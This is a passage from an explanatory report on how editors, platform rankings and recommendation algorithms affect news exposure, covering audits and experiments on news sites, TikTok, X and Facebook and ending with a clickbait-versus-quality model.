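These figures could understate the difference, because people tend to click on whatever editors put at the top. Boczkowski therefore removed the stories that were on both lists, and the gap grew, reaching 50 points at CNN. However, removing shared stories automatically widens any gap. Suppose six of the editors' ten stories and four of the readers' ten are about public affairs, a gap of 20 points. If the lists share four stories, removing them leaves six stories on each list. The difference is still two stories, but the gap is now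 33 points. The larger figure describes the stories on which editors and readers disagreed. It can't show what readers would have clicked on a page without an editor's layout.

The changes over time are more informative. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein (2013), in *An Occasionally Informed Public Misses Too Much*, give the gap at six American sites for the same two weeks of autumn in five successive years:

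| Year | Election | Gap in public-affairs news |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Presidential | 8% |
| 2009 | None | 50% |
| 2010 | Midterm | 23% |
| 2011 | None | 51% |
| 2012 | Presidential | 10% |

In 2011 the only story on all six most-viewed lists was the dismissal of a college football coach, while editors gave prominence to the Greek debt crisis. Around the 2008 election, the gap reversed at the *Washington Post*, where public affairs made up eight of the editors' top ten stories and more than nine of the readers'. At Fox News, public affairs made up only about three of the ten most-clicked stories, even in election week.

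A sudden crisis had an effect similar to that of an election. When Argentina's economy minister resigned and the government nearly fell, readers there turned to public affairs for about five weeks and then went back to their usual choices. Poynter reported that in 2024, an American election year, five of the ten stories with the most reading time across sites that use the analytics service Chartbeat were about the presidential race. The top story was about the arrest of a school shooter's father. Neither the Apple audit nor the 2025 headlines came from a national election season, so the contrast between Apple's lists may have been unusually wide.

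Some political scientists think citizens can reasonably behave this way. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, argued that critics of soft news expect more of citizens than democracy needs. He thought news can work like a burglar alarm, which people ignore until it rings. Bennett replied that much of the existing alarming news is false alarms. A popularity-based list may also miss real alarms that are too dull to attract readers. "Measles cases" was among the typical phrases in Top Stories in 2019, and in October 2025 the editors again featured a rise in cases across the United States. None of the 84 trending headlines mentioned measles.

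### The Guardian's list of what people actually read

A news site can also change what it counts as popular. In February 2024 the *Guardian* added a list called "Deeply read" to its home pages, alongside "Most viewed". The new list compares the time readers actively spend on an article with its length. Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, told Nieman Lab (2024) that staff had long used the same measure internally, shown as a score of one to five clocks. The public list includes only articles from the past 24 hours, uses eight hours of reader data and leaves out anything with very low interest. Without these limits, old or obscure articles with a few devoted readers would have filled it.

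The *Guardian* has not given an exact formula, but dividing reading time by length illustrates the effect. These three articles are invented:

| Article | Page views | Length | Typical reading time | Seconds per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 100,000 | 600 words | 15 seconds | 2.5 |
| Essay on a film | 20,000 | 2,000 words | 240 seconds | 12 |
| Flood warning | 5,000 | 200 words | 50 seconds | 25 |

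Ranking by page views puts the gossip first and the warning last. Ranking by reading time alone puts the essay first, for the same reason that YouTube's watch time favoured long videos. Adjusting reading time for length puts the warning first, because its readers finished it, and the gossip last, because most of its readers left almost at once. Once an article has passed the minimum number of readers, having more doesn't raise its rank, so a good article with a small audience can reach the list.

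Moran told Editor & Publisher that the internal score was meant to balance the risk of clickbait that comes with page views, and that early reactions to the public list were positive. He gave no data on whether the list changed what people read. The score measures how well an article holds its readers, whereas editors in some other newsrooms set news value scores that rate importance. A 200-word plum cake recipe that cooks study for two minutes would score 60 seconds per 100 words, far higher than the flood warning.

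When the list appeared, the most-clicked story on the *Guardian*'s American site was about the political consequences of an Alabama court ruling on IVF, while the most deeply read was about whether Denis Villeneuve's *Dune* films were faithful to the book. At that moment, at least, public affairs ranked higher by clicks than by reading time.

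## TikTok: how much news a feed built on viewing behaviour recommends

When Twitter was chronological, a newspaper's post appeared in the feed of any follower who opened the app soon afterwards. TikTok gives news outlets no such guarantee. Its default feed, called For You, plays one short video at a time from anywhere on the platform. The system learns largely from how long a person watches each video. Following an account is only one of the other signals it uses, along with likes, comments, shares and captions.

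TikTok's For You feed accounted for 96 percent of viewing time in 2025, and 82 percent of users watched nothing else, according to Oh and Rathnayake (2026) in *TikTok's For You Page recommendations during the Scottish Parliament election*. About 90 percent of videos came from accounts the person did not follow in a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 1,000 users' viewing data, summarised in YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025).

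An outlet on TikTok has to find an audience for each video separately. *Computational Study of News Systems* (Hagar, 2023) examined 120 news producers on the platform. The median account had 256,500 followers, but the median video had 4,703 views, less than 2 percent as many. Hagar counted views on each account's five most recent videos, which may have gained more later, so the long-run gap may be somewhat smaller.

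### Sixty new accounts

These figures come from *Algorithmic indifference* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2023), a wider audit that mainly examined how much news TikTok recommends to a new user. Diakopoulos had also worked on the 2019 audit of Apple News.

From December 6 to 17, 2022, the researchers registered five new accounts a day, 60 in all. Software ran each account on TikTok's website for about 40 minutes. It transcribed the sound of every video and compared the words with that day's *New York Times* headlines, which gave a score for the video's similarity to the closest headline. It then either watched the whole video or skipped it, with this probability:

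probability of watching = similarity to the closest headline × the account's interest in news

The researchers set each account's interest at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If a video had a similarity of 0.6, an account with the highest setting had a 60 percent chance of watching it, and one with the lowest had a 12 percent chance.

The accounts received 6,568 videos. None came from the news producers on the researchers' list, and only six were about current events. Those six were two videos shown more than once. A video from the publisher Brut about an attempted mass shooting in Buffalo appeared twice, and a Fox Soccer video about a stray cat at a press conference appeared four times. Food, make-up, comedy and soothing sounds were common among the rest.

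In January 2023 the researchers added five accounts that followed the five largest news producers on their list: Complex, NBC News, E! News, Bleacher Report and NowThis Politics. Only three of the 465 videos these accounts received counted as news. The videos were slightly closer to the day's headlines, with an average similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.23, but some only looked like news, such as one captioned "Scary 911 calls" and another claiming that giants had built ancient monuments in Peru. Three of the five producers mainly cover entertainment or sport, so following them did not clearly show an interest in public affairs.

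The first 60 accounts gave an even weaker sign of interest in news. The average similarity was 0.23, so those with the highest setting would have watched roughly 23 percent of their videos in full, and almost none of those were news. An account can't show an interest in news by watching it if the feed never offers any. Hagar calls this a "cold start problem". TikTok starts new users on videos that are already popular, which include hardly any news, so it gets little information about who would watch more.

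### Too few news accounts, or a system that misses them

The researchers also tested the accounts that TikTok suggests people follow. They began with the pages of the *Washington Post*, NBC News, NPR and PBS News, collected the accounts suggested there, then collected the suggestions on those accounts' pages, and so on for three rounds. They picked out the news accounts by hand and repeated the process from those until no new ones appeared. News accounts made up 18 percent of the 10,361 suggestions and 6 percent of the 2,005 different accounts. When they started from the National Football League and four of its teams, 88 percent of the suggestions were for accounts about American football.

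The comparison is uneven, because the football test ran for only one round and suggestions can drift further from the subject with each round. But drift alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If 88 percent of suggestions stayed on the subject in each round and those that left it never led back, about 68 percent of suggestions in the third round would still be about football.

Hagar and Diakopoulos offer two explanations. TikTok may have too few active news accounts to fill the suggestions, or its system may not recognise news accounts as a group. The first has some support from a Reuters Institute finding, quoted in beSpacific's *Are people actually using TikTok for news?*, that only 49 percent of the world's top news publishers were posting on TikTok at the end of 2022. Publishers had reasons to stay away, starting with the fact that making a video costs more than posting a link.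 Coddington and Lewis (2023), in *The news will not find you on TikTok*, note that TikTok removes links to publishers' sites and has offered them few financial incentives.

The company's own choices may also affect how much news TikTok recommends. In 2018 TikTok merged with Musical.ly, an app for lip-sync and dance videos, and kept much of that app's focus on music. Its employees can also boost videos by hand, a practice called "heating", which Hagar says they have often used to attract influencers and advertisers.

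It matters which explanation is right, since a new ranking can't promote videos that nobody has made. The audit can't show which one is right, because it recorded the videos TikTok recommended but not the pool TikTok chose them from.

### What test accounts can and cannot show

Automated accounts are useful because they all start without a history and record everything they receive. Researchers can change one thing about an account, such as whom it follows, and measure the effect. But these accounts can't show what a typical person sees. Each of the 60 ran for a single session, whereas people use the app for months or years. None of the accounts searched for anything. The software also took up to 30 seconds to process a video, and TikTok's algorithm could have treated the delay as a sign of interest in longer videos.

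A later audit gave TikTok a clearer signal of interest in news and politics. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 automated accounts during the 2024 American election and recorded more than 217,000 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of 1.60 other political videos per session and fewer than 0.30 news videos. Weak signals of interest are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the earlier result.

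Oh and Rathnayake found much more news in the eleven days up to the Scottish election of May 2026. They spent two days using searches and viewing to train one account on news and another on subjects such as memes and hobbies. The table shows what each account then received.

| | News-seeking account | News-averse account |
|---|---|---|
| Videos recorded | 202 | 165 |
| About the election or related issues | 81.2% | under 6% |
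| From established news media | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| From ordinary citizens | 23.3% | 13.9% |

Searching may explain part of the contrast with the American audits, because it lets people look for news that the feed has not recommended. The definition of election content was also broad, including videos about immigration and the health service. The test used one account of each kind, so it can show that a news-heavy feed is possible but not how common it is.

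Oh and Rathnayake argue that TikTok systematically favours less accountable sources over established outlets. Their figures can't establish this, since citizens may have posted many more videos than news organisations did.

### Variety on Douyin

Research on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, seems to suggest the opposite. *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (Shi and Li, 2025) also used automated accounts, and found that they consumed news from a more varied mix of categories than chance would produce. The algorithm contributed more to this variety than the simulated users' choices did.

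Hagar and Diakopoulos measured how much of the feed was news, while Shi and Li measured how varied the news was. If a feed of 1,000 videos included ten news reports, each on a different subject, its news would be varied but would make up only 1 percent of the feed. If it included 500 reports about a single murder trial, half the feed would be news, but all of it would cover one subject. Both findings could therefore be true even of the same app, and Douyin and TikTok are separate apps with different users and videos.

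Variety doesn't measure importance either, because a mix of politics, health and business would be just as varied if the health report were about an actor's diet.

### News in real people's feeds

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of test accounts by asking people to donate their viewing histories. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 624 people in the two months before Germany's 2025 federal election. Political content made up an average of 5 percent of the videos and increased as the election approached. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein had found a similar shift on news sites, where readers turned to public affairs before elections. On TikTok, however, the share of videos from established news outlets stayed at around 1 percent throughout.

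The donors were far from typical. The newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung, which helped collect the data, described an initial group of 681 as mostly female, well educated and aged 20 to 30. About 80 percent supported the Greens or the Left Party, and most said they were very interested in politics. The average German's feed may therefore have contained even less political content.

Estimates of political content also depend on who classifies the videos. For *What's Political on TikTok?* (2026), Greenfield, Wang and colleagues asked 366 American users in the summer of 2023 to mark which videos in their own feeds were political. On average, participants marked 16.85 percent, more than three times the German figure. They often mentioned gender and sexuality rights, race or the police when explaining their choices. When several participants saw the same video, they all agreed on whether it was political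 78 percent of the time.

Very few of the videos the researchers checked came from official news organisations. Of the 2,368 videos that participants considered political, only one came from an account on a published list of politicians, candidates and campaigns. A count limited to official accounts would have missed nearly all of those 2,368 videos.

### Where TikTok's users say they get news

Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026) nevertheless reports that 20 percent of American adults say they regularly get news on TikTok, up from 3 percent in 2020. The share is 39 percent among adults under 30 and 53 percent among TikTok users, close to the 57 percent of Facebook users and 57 percent of X users who regularly get news on those platforms.

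A feed can supply news regularly even if news is a tiny share of its videos. The *Washington Post* analysis covered nearly 15 million videos over six months, or about 80 per person per day. If 1 percent of those came from news outlets, as in the German data, each person would see five or six news outlet videos a week.

In a March 2024 survey by Pew Research Center, 67 percent of people who regularly got news on TikTok said they got some of it from outlets or journalists, 68 percent from influencers or celebrities, and 84 percent from other people they didn't know. These answers may reflect a broader definition of news than the one used in the audits, since some people would include celebrity gossip or popular science.

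Pew Research Center found that news outlets and journalists made up fewer than 1 percent of the accounts that Americans follow on TikTok. Even a chronological feed of followed accounts, like the one researchers have compared with X's ranked feed, might therefore contain little news from outlets on TikTok, unless outlets post much more often than other accounts.

News influencers are also popular on other platforms. The Next Web reports that half of Dutch people aged 18 to 24 follow accounts that comment on or repackage the news. The most popular such account in the Netherlands is an anonymous Instagram channel with 1.2 million followers.

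It is unclear whether the change in TikTok's American ownership has affected how much news people see. In early 2026, Pew Research Center noted that some users had reported being unable to post. TikTok blamed technical problems, and California's governor announced plans to investigate. The share of Americans who regularly get news on TikTok was the same in August 2026 as in 2025, but the news itself could still have changed. The American audits described here all used data from before the ownership change.

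### Little news from outlets, or little that matters?

Whether a video comes from a news outlet is a poor guide to its importance. One of Greenfield and colleagues' participants described a video of a woman talking about new abortion and LGBTQ laws in Tennessee. It could tell viewers about a change in their legal rights, but if she didn't work for an outlet, it would not count as outlet news. The cat at the press conference counted as current events in the 2022 audit. Influencers who repackage reporting can also bring an outlet's work to people who never see the outlet's own videos.

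Relying on unofficial sources may still lower the quality of news. Oostrum, Westera and colleagues studied the TikTok feeds of 57 people aged 16 to 25 (*The Online Political and News Climate In Adolescents' Donated Tiktok Feeds*, 2026). Most of the content about news, politics and social issues came from unofficial sources, which used more emotional, intolerant and impolite language than official ones.

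None of these studies rated videos by the importance of their subjects. Researchers with donated viewing histories could list a month's most important events, judged by death tolls or editors' ratings, and count how many donors saw an accurate video about each, whoever made it.

Hagar recorded the top 100 hashtags in TikTok's "News & Entertainment" category each day for a week in January 2023. Of the 163 hashtags that appeared, 77 percent concerned films, television or music, and none referred to the war in Ukraine. Hashtags are a rough measure, since people can post about a war without using a hashtag, and the category combined news with entertainment.

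AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, examined how TikTok presented NATO around the alliance's 2025 summit in The Hague. It trained accounts in the Netherlands on neutral searches about NATO, then compared their For You feeds with the search results. About 40 percent of the videos in the feeds showed soldiers or weapons, and 19 percent speculated about war. About a third of the search results contained news, and they included more videos about current conflicts and a wider range of views on NATO than the feeds did. A shortage of such videos on TikTok therefore can't fully explain why the feeds favoured weapons.

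## X: the ranked feed compared with the chronological feed

In 2023 X let people switch between For You, its ranked feed, and Following, a chronological feed. Researchers could therefore record both feeds for the same person at the same time, and could randomly assign people to one or the other. The TikTok audits had no such feed to compare with. The studies of X provide the most direct evidence of what ranking adds to a feed and what it removes.

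### The first 100 posts

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe the largest of these experiments in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. X had no part in the study. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

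Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The extension had 784 users at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end. The researchers used software to classify each post by its political content and the type of account that published it.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
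| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from official and other accounts | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Political content, from any account | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |

News outlets lost about 15 places in every 100. Entertainment accounts gained nine of them and political activists six.

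Entertainment and political content both made up a larger share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed, with political content up by almost four percentage points. But the ranked feed showed much less from news outlets, which employ reporters to cover politics. The chronological feed had about four posts from activists for every five from news outlets, while the ranked feed had about twelve for every five.

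Conservative and liberal outlets both lost more than half of their share of posts, so political slant doesn't explain the losses. Conservative outlets fell from 3.2 to 1.3 percent of posts and liberal ones from 8.5 to 3.7 percent. Among all political posts, however, the conservative share rose from 31.3 to 34.2 percent, and it rose both for Democrats and for the combined group of Republicans and independents.

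### Three reasons for caution about the comparison

The ranked feed reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. The added posts could reduce the outlets' share even if the ranking treated outlet posts no worse than others. If half of the ranked feed came from unfollowed accounts, and none of those were news outlets, the outlets' share would fall from 26.7 to about 13.4 percent from the added posts alone. Readers were shown fewer outlet posts, but the figures can't show how much of the fall came from reordering, because the real proportion of added posts may have been different.

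The chronological feed is also a biased standard, because it favours accounts that post often. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much of it as an account that posts once. Many newspapers post all day, so some of the outlets' 26.7 percent may be due to how often they post.

The difference in likes also exaggerates the difference in appeal. Posts in a chronological feed may be only minutes old and have had little time to collect likes, while a ranked feed gives popular posts more exposure, which brings them still more likes. The median describes a typical post better than the average, which a few very popular posts can inflate, but both measures exaggerate the difference in appeal.

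### Views that outlasted the feed

The experiment was effectively two experiments, one for each feed that participants started on. Before it began, 24 percent were using the chronological feed and 76 percent the ranked one. Among those who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared people assigned to switch with people assigned to stay.

People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Among those who switched, 25.2 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky.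 Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

The effect on priorities suggests that a ranked feed can influence which problems people consider important. It can't show whether their new priorities matched the problems' real importance better or worse than their old ones did.

Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these views. The sample was about three times as large, at 3,759 people, so its size is unlikely to be the reason. Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that people who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to. New users of the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. By the end, those chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

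Differences between the two groups of users could also explain the result. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, and were more likely to have a college education and to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such characteristics changed the result little, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as how much users wanted to control what they saw.

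Switching the ranking off changed the news people saw but not their opinions. In the recordings made at the end, people who had left the ranked feed saw more posts from both liberal and conservative outlets than those who had stayed on it. Only 599 people made these recordings, so the size of the change is uncertain. Laws that require platforms to offer a non-personalised feed might also change what people see without reversing the opinions they already hold.

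An experienced user's chronological feed still includes posts from accounts that the ranking once recommended. Comparing the two feeds on a single day may therefore underestimate the effect of years of ranking.

### Anger and stated preferences

The experiment shows which accounts ranking favoured, but not whether users wanted the posts it selected. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had asked users this in an earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

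Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions its author expressed, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its slant and whether it was hostile to the other political side.

The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, or by 0.75 for political tweets alone. A standard deviation here measures how much the chronological tweets typically differed from one another, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Reading them made people feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

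The participants judged the tweets, so their own politics may have influenced what they saw as hostile. The researchers repeated the classification with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and got similar results.

Overall, the ranked feed matched people's stated preferences slightly better than the chronological feed did, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, it matched them worse, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement and stated preference therefore conflicted on politics, where a poor choice is more likely to affect other people.

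Milli and colleagues also tested what ranking by stated preference would do. They gave each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. If someone said yes to six tweets, was indifferent to nine and said no to five, the new feed would contain the six "yes" tweets and four of the "indifferent" ones, chosen at random.

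This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Readers of such a feed might see less abuse but also miss some justified criticism of the politicians they support.

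When the researchers changed the tie-break to favour the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets, hostility fell greatly without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. In the example, this change would affect only the four places that went to tweets the person was indifferent about. Other researchers have since re-ranked live feeds on X by similar criteria.

The pool had only twenty posts, and ranking had already selected about half of them. It may have contained few civil arguments from the other side, whereas a platform could search thousands of posts for them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

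Consistent with this, Epstein and colleagues found that For You amplified posts at odds with users' values. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the effect was unequal between the parties. "Ragebait" means posts designed to provoke anger. A post can conflict with someone's values and still be important, as with many reports of official misconduct.

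### Facebook and Instagram in date order

On X, removing the ranking would more than double the share of posts from news outlets. The equivalent experiment on Meta's platforms shows why removing the ranking isn't a general remedy. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). In this experiment, which Cunningham summarised, time spent on Facebook fell by 20 percent.

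The chronological feed increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it also reduced the amount of uncivil content and the number of slurs people saw.

A likely reason for the increase in untrustworthy content is that Facebook's ranking also lowered the scores of posts that its models rated as false or poor quality, which a strictly chronological feed can't do. Switching to a chronological feed therefore removes these quality controls along with the ranking's incentives to provoke. A chronological feed also has no way to identify important posts, so a flood warning from this morning appears below a joke from this afternoon.

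In the two experiments, ranking slightly increased political content on X and reduced it on Facebook and Instagram. The platforms have different users and ranking weights, and political activists are a large presence on X. A finding about ranked feeds on one platform is therefore weak evidence about another, even though the systems work similarly.

Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, adds that two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either. These results match the half of the experiment on X in which users left a ranked feed, as Meta's users did. Meta did not test the other half, which would have required people not yet exposed to the ranking.

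### What a count of news posts leaves out

None of these three experiments measured how important each post's subject was. The share of posts from news outlets is only a rough proxy for importance, as it is on TikTok.

The drop from 26.7 to 11.3 percent could overstate what readers missed. If a dozen outlets report that a government has fallen, a chronological feed may show all twelve posts. A ranked feed might show only two, but readers would still learn of the event. The published figures are also compatible with a ranking that kept the outlets' celebrity stories and dropped their reports on pensions.

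Researchers could find out by counting how many of the most important events of those weeks appeared at least once in each version of a person's feed. This would be easier for X than for TikTok, because recordings of both versions of the X feed already exist. The count would also distinguish the activists who passed on important news from those who only quarrelled about it.

### Changes to X's ranking in 2026

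X has changed its ranking a great deal since these experiments. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement. The current system uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) that X adapted from Grok, an AI model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk, who also owns X, promised on January 10, 2026, to publish the new code within a week and to repeat this every four weeks, and X released it on January 20.

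Researchers criticised the early releases. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it falsely suggested that outsiders could audit the system. On May 15, X added a version of the ranking process that people could run from beginning to end, along with parts that analyse the content of posts and choose candidate posts.

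In July X began giving more prominence to posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, explained that the system had been missing information about which users were mutuals. Friends had therefore appeared less often in replies, which had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

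The most informative release came on August 13, when X published the weights it was using, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also introduced a tool that shows frequent posters whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts.

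The weights have kept changing. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a user, interprets the latest public code.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply from a mutual | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
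| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would double every score. One "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December, so the penalty has become slightly lighter relative to likes. Mick presents the new figure as a heavier penalty, which is true in absolute terms, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more.

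News might do poorly under these weights. Suppose a newspaper posts a link to its investigation of unsafe school buildings, and the system predicts a 10 percent chance that a given user will open it. In August, opening a link had a weight of 0.2, so this adds 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the score. A 0.4 percent chance of an ordinary reply, with its weight of 5, adds just as much. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that the user will mark the post "not interested", the system subtracts 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.043, more than twice what the link added. An activist's furious summary of the same investigation could easily outscore the newspaper's post by attracting replies.

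The example is invented, and the weights are from 2026, so they can't explain what happened to news outlets in 2023. The weights can also favour important posts. Copying a post's link has the largest positive weight in the table, and a parent might do that to send the school story to other parents. When Twitter published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their own feeds. But people may not want to read about unsafe schools, however serious the danger is.

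In October Musk announced two further changes, one to improve predictions of how long people will view a post and the other to identify posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained when they would take effect or how much they would affect the ranking. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The two measures could favour different posts, since a long article can hold people for minutes even if few finish it, while most readers will finish a two-line warning.

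X is also trying to stop people from gaming the weights. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code describes a rule that gives such posts no credit for the predicted responses. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. If the rule works, it would address part of the problem Facebook had in 2018, when a comment earned a post the same points whether the post deserved it or had merely provoked it.

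Another rule in the code was switched off in early December. It would cut the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 70 percent if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern that X calls "negativity". The rule could suppress quarrels, but it could also suppress emergency notices and news of deaths, which people repost without liking for the same reason that few people "liked" the news from Ferguson. The threshold also looks low, since posts in the ranked feed had about 14 reposts per 100 likes overall in the recordings from 2023.

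Published weights reveal only part of how the feed works, because they multiply predictions from a trained model. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned how much the code could clarify while Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear. Reading the code would not show, for example, whether the model underestimates how many people will reply to a local newspaper's posts. Researchers could test this by running the ranker on posts and user histories that volunteers donate, then comparing its predictions with what the volunteers did. They could also change one weight at a time and measure how many posts about important events enter or leave the top 100.

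## Cheap spectacle: clickbait and AI-generated video

The experiments on X compared two orderings of posts that people had already written. Over a longer period, the ordering also affects what people write, because anyone who posts regularly can see which posts do well and make more like them. A seven-week experiment on some of a platform's users will largely miss this effect.

### Headlines tested on readers

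Some publishers run experiments to find out what attracts readers. Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy, an American site known for emotional headlines, wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million exposures and 5.7 million clicks.

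Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, while positive words lowered it. Among negative emotions, words expressing sadness increased clicks, but words expressing fear reduced them.

The effect is small. The average click-through rate was about 1.5 percent, so a negative word brought roughly one extra click per 2,800 exposures. But an editor can easily add one to every headline. The competing headlines led to the same story, so the differences in clicks came from the wording of the headlines and not from the importance of the subject. The data cover only one site's readers a decade ago, and a click doesn't show that anyone read the article. YouTube tried to correct this weakness of clicks by counting watch time.

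### A model of quality and tricks

An article can contain both clickbait and good work. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks, such as a misleading thumbnail or gratuitous offence, to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality also benefits the user, whereas tricks make the item less pleasant.

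The platform leaves out any item that the user would turn down and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest. The creator of that item receives a payoff of 1. Every creator pays the cost of production, including those whose items nobody sees. In the simplest version of the model:

engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = baseline + quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance)

cost to the creator = quality + (price of tricks × tricks)

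The baseline is what the user gets from an item made with no effort. Tolerance measures how little the user minds tricks. A user rejects an item if its benefit is below zero.

Suppose there are two creators, a baseline of 0.5, a tolerance of 1 and tricks that take no effort to add. A creator can add 0.5 units of tricks to an item of no quality before the user turns it down. Each further unit of tricks requires a unit of quality to keep the user, so quality and tricks rise together. This helps explain why a carefully researched documentary may have a lurid title.

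If one creator always made the same item, the other could win every time by making a slightly more engaging one. So in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, both randomise what they make. In this example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and tricks always exceed quality by 0.5. An item with a quality of 0.6 costs 0.6 to make and wins 60 percent of the time, so creators only break even. Users get no benefit from any item, since the tricks cancel out both the quality and the baseline.

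The table shows the average item that the user sees in this example under four arrangements, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| By engagement, price of tricks 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Random recommendation leaves users better off than engagement ranking does, even though the items have no quality. When the platform picks at random, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so creators invest in neither and users keep the baseline of 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is better for users whenever all users have the same tolerance for tricks and the baseline is positive. If users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them.

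This result makes random feeds look better than they would be in practice. Users in the model differ only in their tolerance, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of real feeds, which is helping people find subjects they care about. A random selection from a real platform would also contain plenty of spam. Cunningham found that people return more often to ranked feeds than to chronological ones, which suggests that they get some value from ranking, although creators in those experiments were still making content for the usual ranking.

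### When costlier tricks lower quality

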